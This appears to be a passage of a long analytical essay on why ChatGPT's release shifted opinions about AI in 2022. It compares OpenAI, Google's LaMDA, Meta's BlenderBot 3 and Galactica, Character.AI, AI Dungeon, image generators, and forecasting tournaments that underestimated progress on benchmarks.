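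Brockman's testers struggled to find uses for the chatbot, so OpenAI looked for narrower products. Kahn reports that it tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions, but lacked the right data to train them. The team also considered releasing a tool for meetings, writing or coding, until Schulman persuaded it to keep the chatbot general. Employees who saw the lack of a specific purpose as a weakness misjudged what people would do with the chatbot. After its release, the public found far more uses for it than OpenAI could have built tools for.

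People at OpenAI disagreed about whether to release ChatGPT. OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch* reports that executives spent a whole meeting on the question, and that some were unsure the chatbot was "something worth our time". Others wanted to wait for something more polished, or for GPT-4. Schulman and Altman wanted to release it, and Schulman made the final decision about two weeks before the end of November.

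OpenAI's hurry to release ChatGPT does not fit the picture of a company that expected little. Altman hoped to beat a competitor to market, according to Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, and The Verge cites a New York Times report that some of the team also worried a competitor would launch first. This suggests they saw some value in releasing a chatbot. Perhaps they expected chatbots to matter eventually but did not expect this one to. Andrew Mayne, who hosts OpenAI's podcast and worked at the company then, remembers Altman telling the staff Christmas party, several weeks after the launch, that the excitement would die down. Altman already knew how many people had tried ChatGPT, but he still underestimated how many would keep using it.

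### How the audience changed the risk

OpenAI judged ChatGPT's safety by comparing it with models that were already available. Schulman told Heaven that the team's biggest concern was that the model made things up, but they reasoned that it would be good enough if it was better than InstructGPT and the other available models. Limited tests before the launch suggested that it was a bit more factual and a bit safer. Staff and outside groups also tried to make it misbehave, and Agarwal said that GPT-3.5 also gave every kind of unwanted answer they found.

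This is a sensible test of whether one answer from ChatGPT is worse than one answer from its predecessor. It says little about total harm. If $N$ people each ask $m$ questions and a share $q$ of the answers is harmful, the expected number of harmful answers is

$$H = N\,m\,q.$$

OpenAI's comparison concerned $q$, but the company's low estimate of demand also led it to underestimate risk. Suppose that it expected 50,000 users, got a million, and was exactly right about $q$ and $m$. The model would still give 20 times as many harmful answers as the company had planned for. Halving $q$ would still leave ten times as many.

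This fits what Agarwal told Heaven, that the model's popularity had made many problems OpenAI already knew about "bubble up and become critical". Users also found ways round the model's refusals, which the team had known was possible. Schulman named one surprise, which was how much people would probe ChatGPT's politics. That depended on who was using it, and the developers who had paid for GPT-3 presumably had less reason to ask about politics.

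OpenAI stayed frank about accuracy after the launch, though a company trying to exploit a sudden success would have had good reason not to be. Less than two weeks later, Altman wrote that it was a mistake to rely on ChatGPT "for anything important right now" (quoted in Newsio, 2022).

### What Google had measured

There are written judgements from Google's researchers that predate ChatGPT, but few from OpenAI's. In January 2020, months before GPT-3, *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) described Meena, a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters. The researchers had people judge whether each of Meena's replies made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation, then averaged the two percentages.

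They needed both because a dull chatbot can easily make sense. To check this, the team invented one that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Judges found 70% of its replies sensible but none specific, so its average was 35%. Meena scored 79%, people scored 86%, and the other chatbots the team tested were at least 23 points behind Meena. These researchers were not underrating chatbots, at least on this measure. Adiwardana and colleagues wrote that a human-level score was potentially within reach if the model got better at predicting text.

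LaMDA, Google's next system, was far larger. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, reported on versions with up to 137 billion parameters. The finished system drafted several replies, discarded any that it rated as unsafe, and ranked the rest by

$$3P(\text{sensible})+P(\text{specific})+P(\text{interesting}),$$

where each $P$ is the model's own estimate of how people would rate the reply. The largest version gave sensible replies 92.3% of the time. People even found its replies more interesting than those written by paid workers, though the researchers pointed out that the workers had little training and no incentive to be interesting.

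LaMDA also checked factual claims by searching for evidence before it replied. In one conversation, its first draft claimed that the Australian sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Joan Miró. That is implausible, since Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s and Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions came in the early 1970s. LaMDA searched, found nothing to support the claim, and instead told the user that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement before she took up sculpture, with a link to a source.

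The step often failed. Known sources supported 73.2% of the replies that made claims about the world. An unsupported reply is not necessarily false, but if replies were independent, a user who received five factual replies in a row would find support for all five only about 21% of the time. Thoppilan and colleagues wrote that LaMDA was still far behind people on safety and factual support. They called their work a recipe for eventually making systems fit for products.

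They also tested whether LaMDA was useful in two roles. In one it taught people about Mount Everest while pretending to be the mountain, and in the other it recommended music. The table compares LaMDA with the same model before its extra training.

| Role and model | Helpful replies | Replies that fit the role |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Everest, before extra training | 18% | 85% |
| Mount Everest, LaMDA | 65% | 91% |
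| Music, before extra training | 31% | 84% |
| Music, LaMDA | 57% | 89% |

Playing a part took almost no extra work, but being helpful depended heavily on the training and the search tools. InstructGPT showed the same pattern, and Google's researchers knew about it when OpenAI's did.

Google's main test of LaMDA's quality used 1,477 conversations of at most three turns, many of them small talk such as "Do you like cats?" A system could do well on these without ever writing a cover letter or finding a bug in a program. OpenAI's customers mostly wanted pieces of writing, and Google's scores didn't measure how well LaMDA could produce them. So the researchers rated LaMDA's conversation highly and its reliability poorly, probably fairly in both cases, but published little about the abilities that later made ChatGPT popular.

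### Why Google held LaMDA back

LaMDA became famous in the summer of 2022, when Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had been testing it, said publicly that it was sentient. The Peak treats the claim as plainly untrue but also as a sign of how advanced the system was. The claim is only weak evidence of that, since people have long attributed feelings to much simpler programs. If anything, Lemoine's case shows that a person with inside access can also overestimate a system.

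The episode did confirm one of Google's fears. Thoppilan and colleagues had warned in January that people might attribute a personality to such a system, and that conversation indistinguishable from a human's in some respects was "now quite likely". When Google let outsiders try LaMDA that August, in an app called AI Test Kitchen, it confined them to a few narrow activities, including one in which LaMDA would talk only about dogs. This limited the damage a bad answer could do, but it also kept Google from learning what people would ask for without those restrictions.

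Two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Google's staff asked their executives about it at a company meeting, CNBC reported. One employee, quoted by Entrepreneur, asked whether it was a "missed opportunity for Google, considering we've had LaMDA for a while?" According to techyes (2022), Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, answered that Google's models were just as capable as OpenAI's. Dean said the company had to move "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the risk to its reputation. According to Gizmodo, the worry was that a chatbot's mistakes might make people doubt Google's other products.

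Executives facing worried employees would be likely to say that their models were as good as the competitor's, and outsiders could not check because no one had published a direct comparison of LaMDA with ChatGPT. But Google had already documented a reason for caution in January, when it reported in its LaMDA paper that more than a quarter of the model's factual replies lacked support. People expect correct answers from a search engine, and may be more forgiving of a free experiment from a little-known company. Google and OpenAI could therefore have agreed on how often a chatbot made things up and still made opposite decisions about releasing one.

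Google had another reason to hesitate, which does not appear in the accounts of the meeting. Kahn reports that search brought in $120 billion for Google in the first nine months of 2022. A chatbot that gives one direct answer leaves less room for the links and advertisements that earned this money. I don't know how much this influenced Google's executives, but it would have added to the reputational argument for caution.

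Google seems to have misjudged demand. 9to5Google (2022) quotes Dean as saying that the conversational approach "really strikes a need that people seem to have", which sounds as if he had just learned this. Kahn also mentions reports that Google declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. Google had known for most of a year what its own chatbot could do, so it was more likely alarmed to learn that millions of people would put up with the mistakes than to learn what a chatbot could do.

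Not everyone who had worked on LaMDA shared the company's view. Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, two of its creators, had left Google by the time the paper appeared, and they founded Character.AI, which offers chatbots to the public. Evidently, at least some of the people who knew the system best were willing to bet that the public wanted a chatbot.

### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic also had a chatbot before ChatGPT came out. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It said that it was cautious about showing off its most advanced work partly because it did not want to speed up AI progress, and that it began to offer Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

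This story suits a company that markets itself on safety, and Anthropic told it only after ChatGPT had succeeded. But the dates are credible, because its researchers published a detailed paper in April 2022 on training a helpful and harmless assistant with human feedback. If the account is right, Anthropic is close to a counterexample to the second premise, because it held Claude back partly in the belief that the model was good enough that releasing it would make other companies hurry. Anthropic may still have misjudged how many people would want a chatbot, but its account includes no estimate of that.

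In January 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a small online gathering of journalists and executives that ChatGPT was "not particularly innovative" in its underlying techniques, though he thought it was well put together. He added that several other companies had very similar technology, and that Google and Meta had a lot to lose by releasing systems that make things up. Meta had already faced this problem with Galactica, which it had withdrawn two months earlier.

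Many people heard this as sour grapes, and LeCun did have reasons to play down a competitor's success. He had also long doubted that language models would lead to human-level intelligence. But he was talking about techniques, and a system built entirely from known techniques can still do things that earlier systems could not, so we can't tell from his remark how capable he thought ChatGPT was. He was probably right about the techniques, since Leike, who worked for the competitor and had good reason to claim a breakthrough, described the technology in much the same way.

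## How the form of release changed judgement in 2022

If LeCun and Leike were right that ChatGPT contained little new technology, something else must explain why it changed so many people's minds about AI. The third premise of the overhang argument is that the form of release changed more minds than any new ability did. ChatGPT alone can't test this premise because too much changed at once. But between 2019 and 2022, companies released other language models and image generators in quite different ways, and people recorded what they thought of them.

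### What makes up a release

Price affects which model people judge. In the summer of 2020, anyone could play the text adventure game AI Dungeon for free, but playing with the full GPT-3 cost $10 a month, according to Publishers Weekly's *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons* (2020). Someone who found the free version's stories muddled was judging a weaker model fairly, but could easily have thought they were judging GPT-3.

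Many people who could have used GPT-3 did not know how. In *How to use the GPT-3 language model*, Willison (2022) described a Twitter poll asking whether people had tried it. By far the most common answer was "No, I don't know how to". Willison, a programmer, blamed OpenAI's marketing of GPT-3 as an API, which sounds like a lot of work, although the Playground was only a text box with an "Execute" button. The poll was informal, but a programmer's followers probably know more about software than most people, so the wider public is unlikely to have done better.

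Almost everyone has sent messages, so newcomers know what to do with a chat window. It may also lead them to expect too much. The analyst Benedict Evans, whom Willison quotes, argues that a chatbot looks like a finished product even when its answers are wrong or useless.

A waiting list leaves people to judge a system by samples that others have picked, and it may still deter them after it has ended. OpenAI dropped the waiting list for GPT-3 in November 2021. In 2022 Willison, who had been playing with the model for a few months, still wrote that the list was "apparently" gone.

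A bad first answer matters less when the user can reply and the model still has the earlier conversation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's first answer satisfies people 60% of the time and that a complaint fixes half the failures. A user who can reply would then be satisfied $0.6+0.4\times0.5=80\%$ of the time with the same model. Playground users could get much the same effect by leaving the earlier text in the box and writing underneath it, but they had to think of doing so.

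Politeness can hide both a model's weaknesses and its strengths. A model that apologises and tries again seems more capable than one that insults the user. But if it politely declines a request, the user can't tell whether it was unable to help or had been trained not to. Rules about permitted use can also hide strengths. When OpenAI reviewed apps that used GPT-3, it asked how open-ended each one was, which favoured narrow products. Someone who had used GPT-3 only to write advertisements had no reason to think it could explain the Moon landing.

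People who have not tried a system see only what users choose to post, so ease of sharing matters most for them. Reading these posts is also a poor substitute for getting your own results. Sotala (2020), in *GPT-3 space opera*, described playing a prince with a fleet of starships in AI Dungeon. Sotala had already seen other people's GPT-3 games, but still found it "scary" to type in random things and get a fitting response much of the time.

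Clark made a similar point in the newsletter issue that warned of a capability overhang. In Clark's experience, "a demo is worth about ten thousand words", and five minutes with a working model could convey as much as an hour of talking. No experiment supports the number, which reflects one person's experience of showing models to people. Demonstrators also choose what to show, so the audience may overestimate the model.

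### A game that changed its model

AI Dungeon comes fairly close to separating the effect of the format from that of the model, because the format changed before the model did.

In December 2019 Nick Walton, the creator of AI Dungeon, released a version of the game that ran on the full GPT-2. People had to start it from a web page for running code, and 100,000 played in the first week. Every session copied five gigabytes of data, and the bill reached $50,000 in three days, according to 50 Years of Text Games' *2019*. Walton took the game offline and then brought it back in a form that needed no code. By February 2020 more than a million people had played. The audience grew roughly tenfold while the model was still GPT-2, though word of mouth would have brought in some of the new players anyway.

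The model's larger audience did not necessarily think highly of it. One reviewer compared the game to "undergrad improv with a really terrible partner", and another called it "messy yet occasionally flabbergasting".

In the summer of 2020 Walton's company, Latitude, began offering paying players GPT-3 but left the game otherwise much the same. Walton told Publishers Weekly that players could tell very clearly when the company switched them over. He had a financial interest in saying so, but Janelle Shane, an AI researcher who had tried both versions, agreed. She had played the older version as a goose. When she played as a goose again in July, the game was much better at keeping track of her wings and beak. She still doubted that GPT-3 could replace writers, because some of its responses were dull and some were offensive. A reviewer at Gizmodo thought the game was far better than earlier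 text adventures but still limited.

People's opinions therefore rose when the model improved, even though the format hardly changed. Even players of a fantasy game could recognise a stronger model, which suggests that format does not explain all of the later change in opinion.

AI Dungeon players were in a worse position to judge how good GPT-3 was in general. In August 2020, Walton (2020) warned people who were using the game to evaluate GPT-3 that it was "a poor test". Latitude had trained the model further on text adventures, blocked some of its output and fed it only about the last 1,000 tokens of each story. When a player started with a custom prompt, GPT-2 wrote the first continuation, because Latitude wanted to stop people from using the game as a back door to OpenAI's API. One person replied that they were seeing more demonstrations of GPT-3 from AI Dungeon than from the API itself.

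Marcus and Davis had screened their test prompts in the game before running them on GPT-3. If they entered these as custom prompts while this rule applied, they did part of the screening on the older model.

### Two free demonstrations from Meta

In August 2022 Meta let Americans chat for free on a web page with BlenderBot 3, which had 175 billion parameters, the same size as GPT-3. OpenAI did not yet offer anything like this. BlenderBot 3 could search the internet, and it remembered facts about the user and displayed them (Meta AI, 2022). In some respects this format was better than ChatGPT's.

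People mostly noticed how strange and offensive Meta's chatbot could be. Thorbecke reported for CNN, in *It didn’t take long for Meta’s new chatbot to say something offensive*, that in conversations it claimed to be "alive" and "human", to watch anime and to have an Asian wife. It also claimed that Donald Trump was still president. Within days, it was also repeating anti-Semitic conspiracy theories, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s AI Chatbot Repeats Election and Anti-Semitic Conspiracies* (2022).

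Meta defended the demonstration with figures from its users. About a quarter of participants had given feedback, covering 260,000 of the chatbot's messages. They flagged 0.11% as inappropriate, 1.36% as nonsensical and 1% as off-topic. The first figure comes to about 290 messages, easily enough for a week of bad headlines. In a conversation with ten replies, if errors were independent, the chance of getting at least one inappropriate reply would be about 1%. The chance of getting at least one nonsensical or off-topic reply would be

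$$1-(1-0.0236)^{10}\approx 21\%.$$

Most users therefore probably never saw the kind of reply reported in the news, though perhaps one in five would have seen the chatbot lose track of the conversation. The true figures may be higher, because bored or amused users have little reason to flag a reply.

Meta also compared BlenderBot 3 with GPT-3 on topical questions and found BlenderBot 3's answers more up to date 82% of the time and more specific 76% of the time. This is unsurprising, since BlenderBot 3 could look things up, and the comparison didn't test how well it could do tasks such as writing a cover letter. Meta had put much of its effort into making the chatbot engaging by giving it a personality and empathy. Google's tests of LaMDA had already shown that a model can play a role well and still not be very helpful.

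Galactica, which Meta released on 15 November, was a language model for scientists. Visitors to its website could type a request and get a document back. LeCun tweeted that it would generate "a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything" (Hasnain, 2022). That evening, people on MetaFilter's *Next Into the AI Woodchipper* (2022) were sharing its comparison of deflector shields with proton torpedoes and its study of whether hamsters could test laser weapons. One critic called the results "hilariously bad" (Al-Sibai, *Facebook Takes Down AI That Churns Out Fake Academic Papers*). Meta took the demonstration down after three days.

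Two weeks later, ChatGPT became enormously popular even though it also made things up. Joelle Pineau, who helped run Meta's AI research, argued in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) that people had judged a research project as if it were a product. She said that Galactica invented things less often than other models because it had learned from scientific papers, though she gave no figures in the interview. The biologist Carl Bergstrom, a critic of Galactica, instead faulted Meta for presenting it as a place to get facts when it behaved like autocomplete, according to an article reposted by World Culture Pictorial.

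All three systems came with warnings, so a lack of them can't explain why people treated the systems so differently. The Galactica page carried four disclaimers about invented content, according to one of its creators, quoted in Willison (2023). Users of BlenderBot 3 had to acknowledge that it could make untrue or offensive statements, and OpenAI listed ChatGPT's faults at length. A more likely reason is what each company said its system was for. Meta promised references and formulas to scientists, who need these to be correct, while OpenAI invited people to try a chatbot. But the same creator admitted that the team had released a base model "without checks", so Galactica also lacked the instruction training that ChatGPT had. Either difference might account for Galactica's reception.

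### A chatbot for made-up characters

Character.AI complicates the idea that the chat window made the difference. Shazeer and De Freitas, who had helped create LaMDA, opened it to the public on 16 September 2022, almost eleven weeks before ChatGPT. Anyone who registered could talk to imitations of Albert Einstein or Sherlock Holmes, or create a character of their own.

The announcement got only about 380 likes on Twitter in five months, according to Know Your Meme, and the site grew as users shared their conversations. The Spokesman-Review's *‘Chat’ with Musk, Trump or Xi* reported hundreds of thousands of user interactions in the first three weeks. ChatGPT gained its first million users much faster, even if each of those interactions came from a different person.

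Those who did try it were often impressed. Reddit users thought it much better than Replika, an established companion app, and one user told the founders that a chatbot had helped with some emotional struggles. The reporter got good book recommendations from a character called Librarian Linda. Other users complained that the characters promoted diversity or were biased about Taiwan.

Every chat on Character.AI carried the reminder "Everything Characters say is made up!" De Freitas compared it to the notice that a film is based on real events, which lets the audience enjoy the story without expecting the truth. The reminder probably spared the company the backlash Galactica got, but it also gave users little reason to take a correct answer as evidence of the model's knowledge. According to The Decoder's *Unicorn startup Character.AI struggles with waifus and copyrights*, the founders had meant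 the chatbots to help with travel plans, programming and languages, but users put them to other uses. Fortune (2023) reported that by July 2023 users had sent 36 million messages to a version of the video game plumber Mario and nearly 133 million to characters from another game.

Character.AI disclosed little about its model, so it is hard to say whether the model could have done what ChatGPT did. If it could, then offering a strong model in an open chat window was not enough to change the public's mind when the company presented the chats as fiction. If the model was less capable, the case is closer to that of BlenderBot 3.

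### What the cases have in common, and what they don't

| System | Access in 2022 | What the user saw | Strength of the model | Typical verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and text-davinci-002 | Open to developers; free credit, then payment by the token | A text box inside a developer's tool | Strong | Impressive to many who tried it; most people had not |
| AI Dungeon with GPT-3 | Subscription | A story that the player helped to write | Strong, but adjusted for adventures | Fun, and much more coherent than before |
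| BlenderBot 3 | Free in the United States | A chat window | As large as GPT-3, with weaker answers | Odd and sometimes offensive |
| Character.AI | Open to anyone who registered | A chat with an invented character | Uncertain | Good company |
| Galactica | Free for three days | A box that produced documents | A base model for science | Plausible nonsense |
| ChatGPT | Free to anyone who signed up | A general chat window | Strong, with instruction and dialogue training | Useful as well as surprising |

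BlenderBot 3 is good evidence that a free chat window was not enough to change judgement, and GPT-3 is good evidence that a strong model behind an API was not enough either. We can't tell from the table whether a system needed both, because ChatGPT is the only one that clearly had both, and it differed from the others in many other ways. The seven features of a release described above, if each is simply present or absent, can be combined in $2^7=128$ ways, so we can't work out how much each feature contributed by comparing only six systems.

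Timing is a further difficulty, because ChatGPT came out after a summer in which image generators had got people talking about AI, and during a month of rumours about GPT-4. BlenderBot 3 had neither advantage. The records also differ. Much of what survives about Meta's systems comes from journalists and critics looking for faults, whereas in ChatGPT's first week people were telling each other what they had done with it. One person who worked in higher education and had never formally learned to code had used it to write a spreadsheet macro that saved a few hours.

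People who used GPT-3 for similar work often already thought highly of it. In July 2022, Willison called it "shockingly effective" at explaining computer code. ChatGPT may therefore have changed who was judging language models more than it changed the opinions of people who knew them. Suppose people who have tried a good model rate it 7 out of 10, and everyone else guesses 3. If the share who have tried one rises from 0.1% to 14%, the average rating rises from 3.0 to about 3.6, even though no earlier user has changed their mind. The third premise explains that sort of change fairly convincingly, but it is less convincing as a claim that the same person would have rated the same model much higher in a chat window, because early users of GPT-3 were enthusiasts and may have been easier to impress.

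An experiment could test the second claim by randomly assigning people to four groups, each using either text-davinci-002 or ChatGPT's model in either the Playground or a chat window. Everyone would attempt the same tasks and then say what they thought the model could do. Comparing the two text-davinci-002 groups would show the effect of the chat window, and comparing the two Playground groups would show the effect of the model. The experiment could also show whether the chat window helped one model more than the other, which comparing separate launches could not. It would not measure the effects of price, publicity or the influence of friends.

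### Image generators as a second case

OpenAI widened access to its image generator, DALL-E 2, in stages. In spring 2022 it was available to a small group of artists, researchers and trusted users. In May the company began adding up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list (*DALL·E 2 research preview update*, 2022). Two months later it started inviting a million people, according to *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022). Admitting that many at the May rate would have taken about 19 years.

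OpenAI ended the waiting list for DALL·E on 28 September, when more than 1.5 million people were making over 2 million images a day (OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022)). Five weeks later, OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022) reported more than 3 million people and over 4 million images a day. The number of users had doubled, while each still made about 1.3 images a day on average. Ending the waiting list brought in more people, but they seem to have used the system about as much as earlier users did.

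However, people did not need access to DALL-E to be surprised by it. A Washington Post article from the day the waiting list ended, quoted by Sutherland, reported that DALL-E had been dazzling people since April and had "startled even jaded internet users" with AI's progress. Most of those people can only have seen other users' pictures. People can judge a picture in a second, but a long conversation takes minutes to read, and readers may suspect that someone has edited it. The form of release may therefore have mattered less for opinions of image generators than for opinions of chatbots.

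Craiyon, a weaker system originally called DALL-E mini, had no waiting list and went viral. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion Is the Most Important AI Art Model Ever* took this as proof that people want to make pictures themselves instead of looking at other people's. It also judged that Craiyon was good for memes but nowhere near what most professionals needed, so its popularity didn't mean that people thought it was very capable. Free access had not helped BlenderBot 3 as much, perhaps because its mistakes, such as false claims about an election, weren't funny in the way that badly drawn faces were.

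Stable Diffusion combined open access with high quality. Stability AI released it on 22 August 2022, and people could use it on a website or download it and change it as they liked. The Algorithmic Bridge considered it comparable to DALL-E 2 and gave the website's price as £0.01 an image, against $0.03 for DALL-E. Before the public release, ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) noted that Stable Diffusion also lacked the filters that stopped DALL-E 2 from depicting public figures.

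Six days after that release, Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, described what people were already doing with the model. One had made a crude drawing of a domed city in a desert, given it to the model with a written description, and got back a detailed painting with the same layout. Willison had never managed to control the layout of DALL-E's pictures with words alone. Someone else was building a Photoshop plug-in, and another user had put a clip from Disney's *Aladdin* through the model frame by frame to make it look three-dimensional.

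These users were finding new ways to use a model released less than a week before, which is how people close an elicitation gap. OpenAI also learned from its users, adding a feature to DALL-E that extends a picture beyond its original borders after artists told the company what they wanted. But DALL-E's users had to wait for OpenAI to add the feature, while Stable Diffusion's users could write the software themselves.

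## How far forecasters misjudged the pace

Unlike users of Stable Diffusion, who could run the model at home, forecasters have to judge models that nobody has built yet. Some wrote down numbers and dates before ChatGPT came out, which lets us test the fourth premise of the overhang argument, that people misjudged the pace of progress because they underrated the systems they already had.

Those are separate errors. Let $A_t$ be the best score that the models existing at time $t$ could reach on a benchmark, and let $O_t$ be the part of it that nobody has yet managed to get out of them. The published record is then $R_t=A_t-O_t$, and from one year to the next it changes by

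$$R_{t+1}-R_t=(A_{t+1}-A_t)-(O_{t+1}-O_t).$$

The record can jump because the models improved or because somebody found a better way to use existing ones. A constant overhang doesn't affect how much the record changes. Forecasters usually see only the record, so they can misjudge either cause without knowing which one they got wrong.

### A contest set in 2021

In August 2021, Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt's research group opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Forecasters predicted the best score any system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first year's forecasts with the results.

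| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics, with no answers to choose from | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from high school to postgraduate level | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising pictures that someone has altered to fool the system | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

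The best score on the MATH benchmark in August 2021 was 6.9%. The forecasters expected it to nearly double in a year and to pass 50% by June 2025. Steinhardt had thought the 2025 forecast was surprisingly high, but a system passed 50% in 2022, three years earlier than the forecasters expected.

Much of that miss was due to luck. The 50.3% result came out on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline, apparently by coincidence. If it had come out a day later, the record would still have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. Steinhardt mentions no similar coincidence for MMLU, where the forecasts were 11 points too low.

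The forecasters also gave probabilities for other scores, and both the MATH and the MMLU results fell in the far tail of their distributions. This was partly because Hypermind's software limited how wide a range anyone could enter. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who had published his predictions, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider range would have captured the MMLU result. He thought his MATH forecast would very likely have missed anyway, and called it "quite poor".

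The MATH forecast was wrong even with better pay and better software. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting track record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 to predict the highest MATH score in 2026, using a tool that allowed any range. The group gave only about a one in four chance that the highest score would be above 50.3% by then.

The system that reached 50.3% was Minerva, a Google language model with further training on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text. It wrote out its steps and chose its final answer by majority vote over many attempts. The extra training raised $A$, and the written steps and voting probably reduced $O$. One reader of Steinhardt's post recalled that the only MATH results at the time of the forecasts came from a fine-tuned GPT-2 and from GPT-3 without either technique. The forecasters may therefore have started from a figure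 that was too low even for the models of 2021. We can't tell how much too low from Minerva's score, because Minerva was a new model.

Steinhardt suspected that the typical machine learning researcher would have done even worse than the forecasters. The evidence is thin, since no such researchers had registered predictions. He relied on his own reaction to the 2025 forecast, his impression that he expected faster progress than most colleagues, and a remark from at least one person that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

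### Corrections made before ChatGPT

In July 2022, soon after the MATH surprise, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. Steinhardt (2023) reported the results in *AI forecasting two years in*. The MATH record had reached 69.6%, the 41st percentile of his forecast, so he had expected slightly more progress. The MMLU result was at his 66th percentile, so he had expected slightly less progress there. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit predictions, was similar on the same date and did perhaps a little better.

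Hypermind's forecasters had until mid-August and could read Steinhardt's reasoning first. They did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range. In July, their middle estimate for MMLU was 72.5%. Steinhardt objected at the time that combining two already described systems, Minerva and DeepMind's Chinchilla, would give about 74.2%. The forecasters expected less from a whole year of research than someone could apparently have got by combining existing systems. This is the clearest case of forecasters misjudging the pace because they overlooked an overhang.

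Steinhardt acknowledged that two benchmarks are not many. But the dates matter for the fourth premise because the worst errors on these benchmarks came in 2021, and Steinhardt and the Metaculus forecasters had largely corrected theirs by July 2022, four months before ChatGPT. The low scores that misled people and the high scores that led them to revise their forecasts were both in published research, so the lack of a free chat window can't explain the errors.

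Secrecy kept one important result from most forecasters. A participant in the 2022 contests commented on Steinhardt's post that they had skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score "many months before the public". GPT-4 set the MMLU record that Hypermind's forecasters failed to predict. Another reader argued that insiders should bet on what they know because that makes forecasts more accurate, and others replied that people who have promised secrecy must not trade on what they know. Some of the information that outsiders lacked in 2022 was therefore about a new model, and studying GPT-3 more closely would not have revealed it.

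The rules of a question also affect how fast progress appears. The MATH forecasts excluded calculators, because a system with a calculator could try a thousand possible answers to a problem instead of solving it. In August 2023, a few weeks after the deadline, researchers reported that GPT-4 scored 84.3% when it could write and run programs, about 15 points above the official record. A forecaster could predict the official figure exactly and still underestimate what a user with the right harness could get done.

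### The tournament and the mathematics olympiad

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was a larger test, with 80 superforecasters (generalists with strong records of prediction) and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear war. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade each other, and stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022. ChatGPT came out 30 days later, so it cannot have influenced their answers.

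By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened. QuALITY tests understanding of long passages.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The MATH score that systems reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The MMLU score that systems reached | 7.2% | 25% |
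| The QuALITY score that systems reached | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average the superforecasters gave these outcomes 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups expected too little, and the superforecasters expected less.

A common way to grade a probability is the logarithmic score, $\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If the true chance of an event is $q$, a forecaster who says $p$ will score on average

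$$q\ln p+(1-q)\ln(1-p),$$

which is highest when $p=q$, so it pays to be honest. For the olympiad, the scores are

$$\ln 0.023\approx -3.8,\qquad \ln 0.086\approx -2.5.$$

Someone who said 50% would have scored $-0.7$. The experts beat the superforecasters by 1.3, and both did much worse than a coin.

If AI systems had failed to win gold, the superforecasters would have scored $\ln 0.977\approx-0.02$ and the experts $\ln 0.914\approx-0.09$. The superforecasters would have beaten the experts by only about 0.07, and they would need about 20 such wins to make up for losing this question. The score on a single unlikely event therefore mostly reflects whether the event happened. Even if a forecaster's 2.3% forecasts are perfectly calibrated, about one in 43 of the events will happen, and people are most likely to write about that one.

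The four AI questions together are better evidence. Multiplying the ratios of the experts' probabilities to the superforecasters' gives

$$\frac{21.4}{9.3}\times\frac{25}{7.2}\times\frac{43.5}{20.1}\times\frac{8.6}{2.3}\approx 65,$$

so what happened was 65 times as likely on the experts' numbers, if the questions were independent. They clearly were not. All four depended on how fast language models improved, and a forecaster who was wrong about that would be wrong four times for the same reason. The real weight of the evidence lies somewhere between that of one question and that of four.

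The superforecasters' early answers show how much they depended on news. In the first stage, around July 2022, they gave only a 5% chance that the MATH record would exceed 55% in 2024. Minerva reached 50% at about that time. Steinhardt thought they had failed to foresee the result, though some may have run out of time. He also thought the experts may have done better simply because they heard of it sooner. By the final stage, at least one participant had read about the Hypermind contest and wrote, "I take that as a warning to not underestimate future progress," but the group still underestimated it.

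By contrast, forecasters overestimated progress on the tournament's climate questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had predicted 32 times as much and the experts 60 times as much.

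In both fields, the experts expected faster technical change than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI, which moved quickly, and less accurate on climate technology, which did not. The experts in the two fields were different people, but the pattern is a reason to doubt that the AI experts did better only because they understood AI. Enthusiasm for their own field may also have led them to expect fast progress, which turned out to be right for AI. Across all the short-run questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

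### When researchers expected human-level machines

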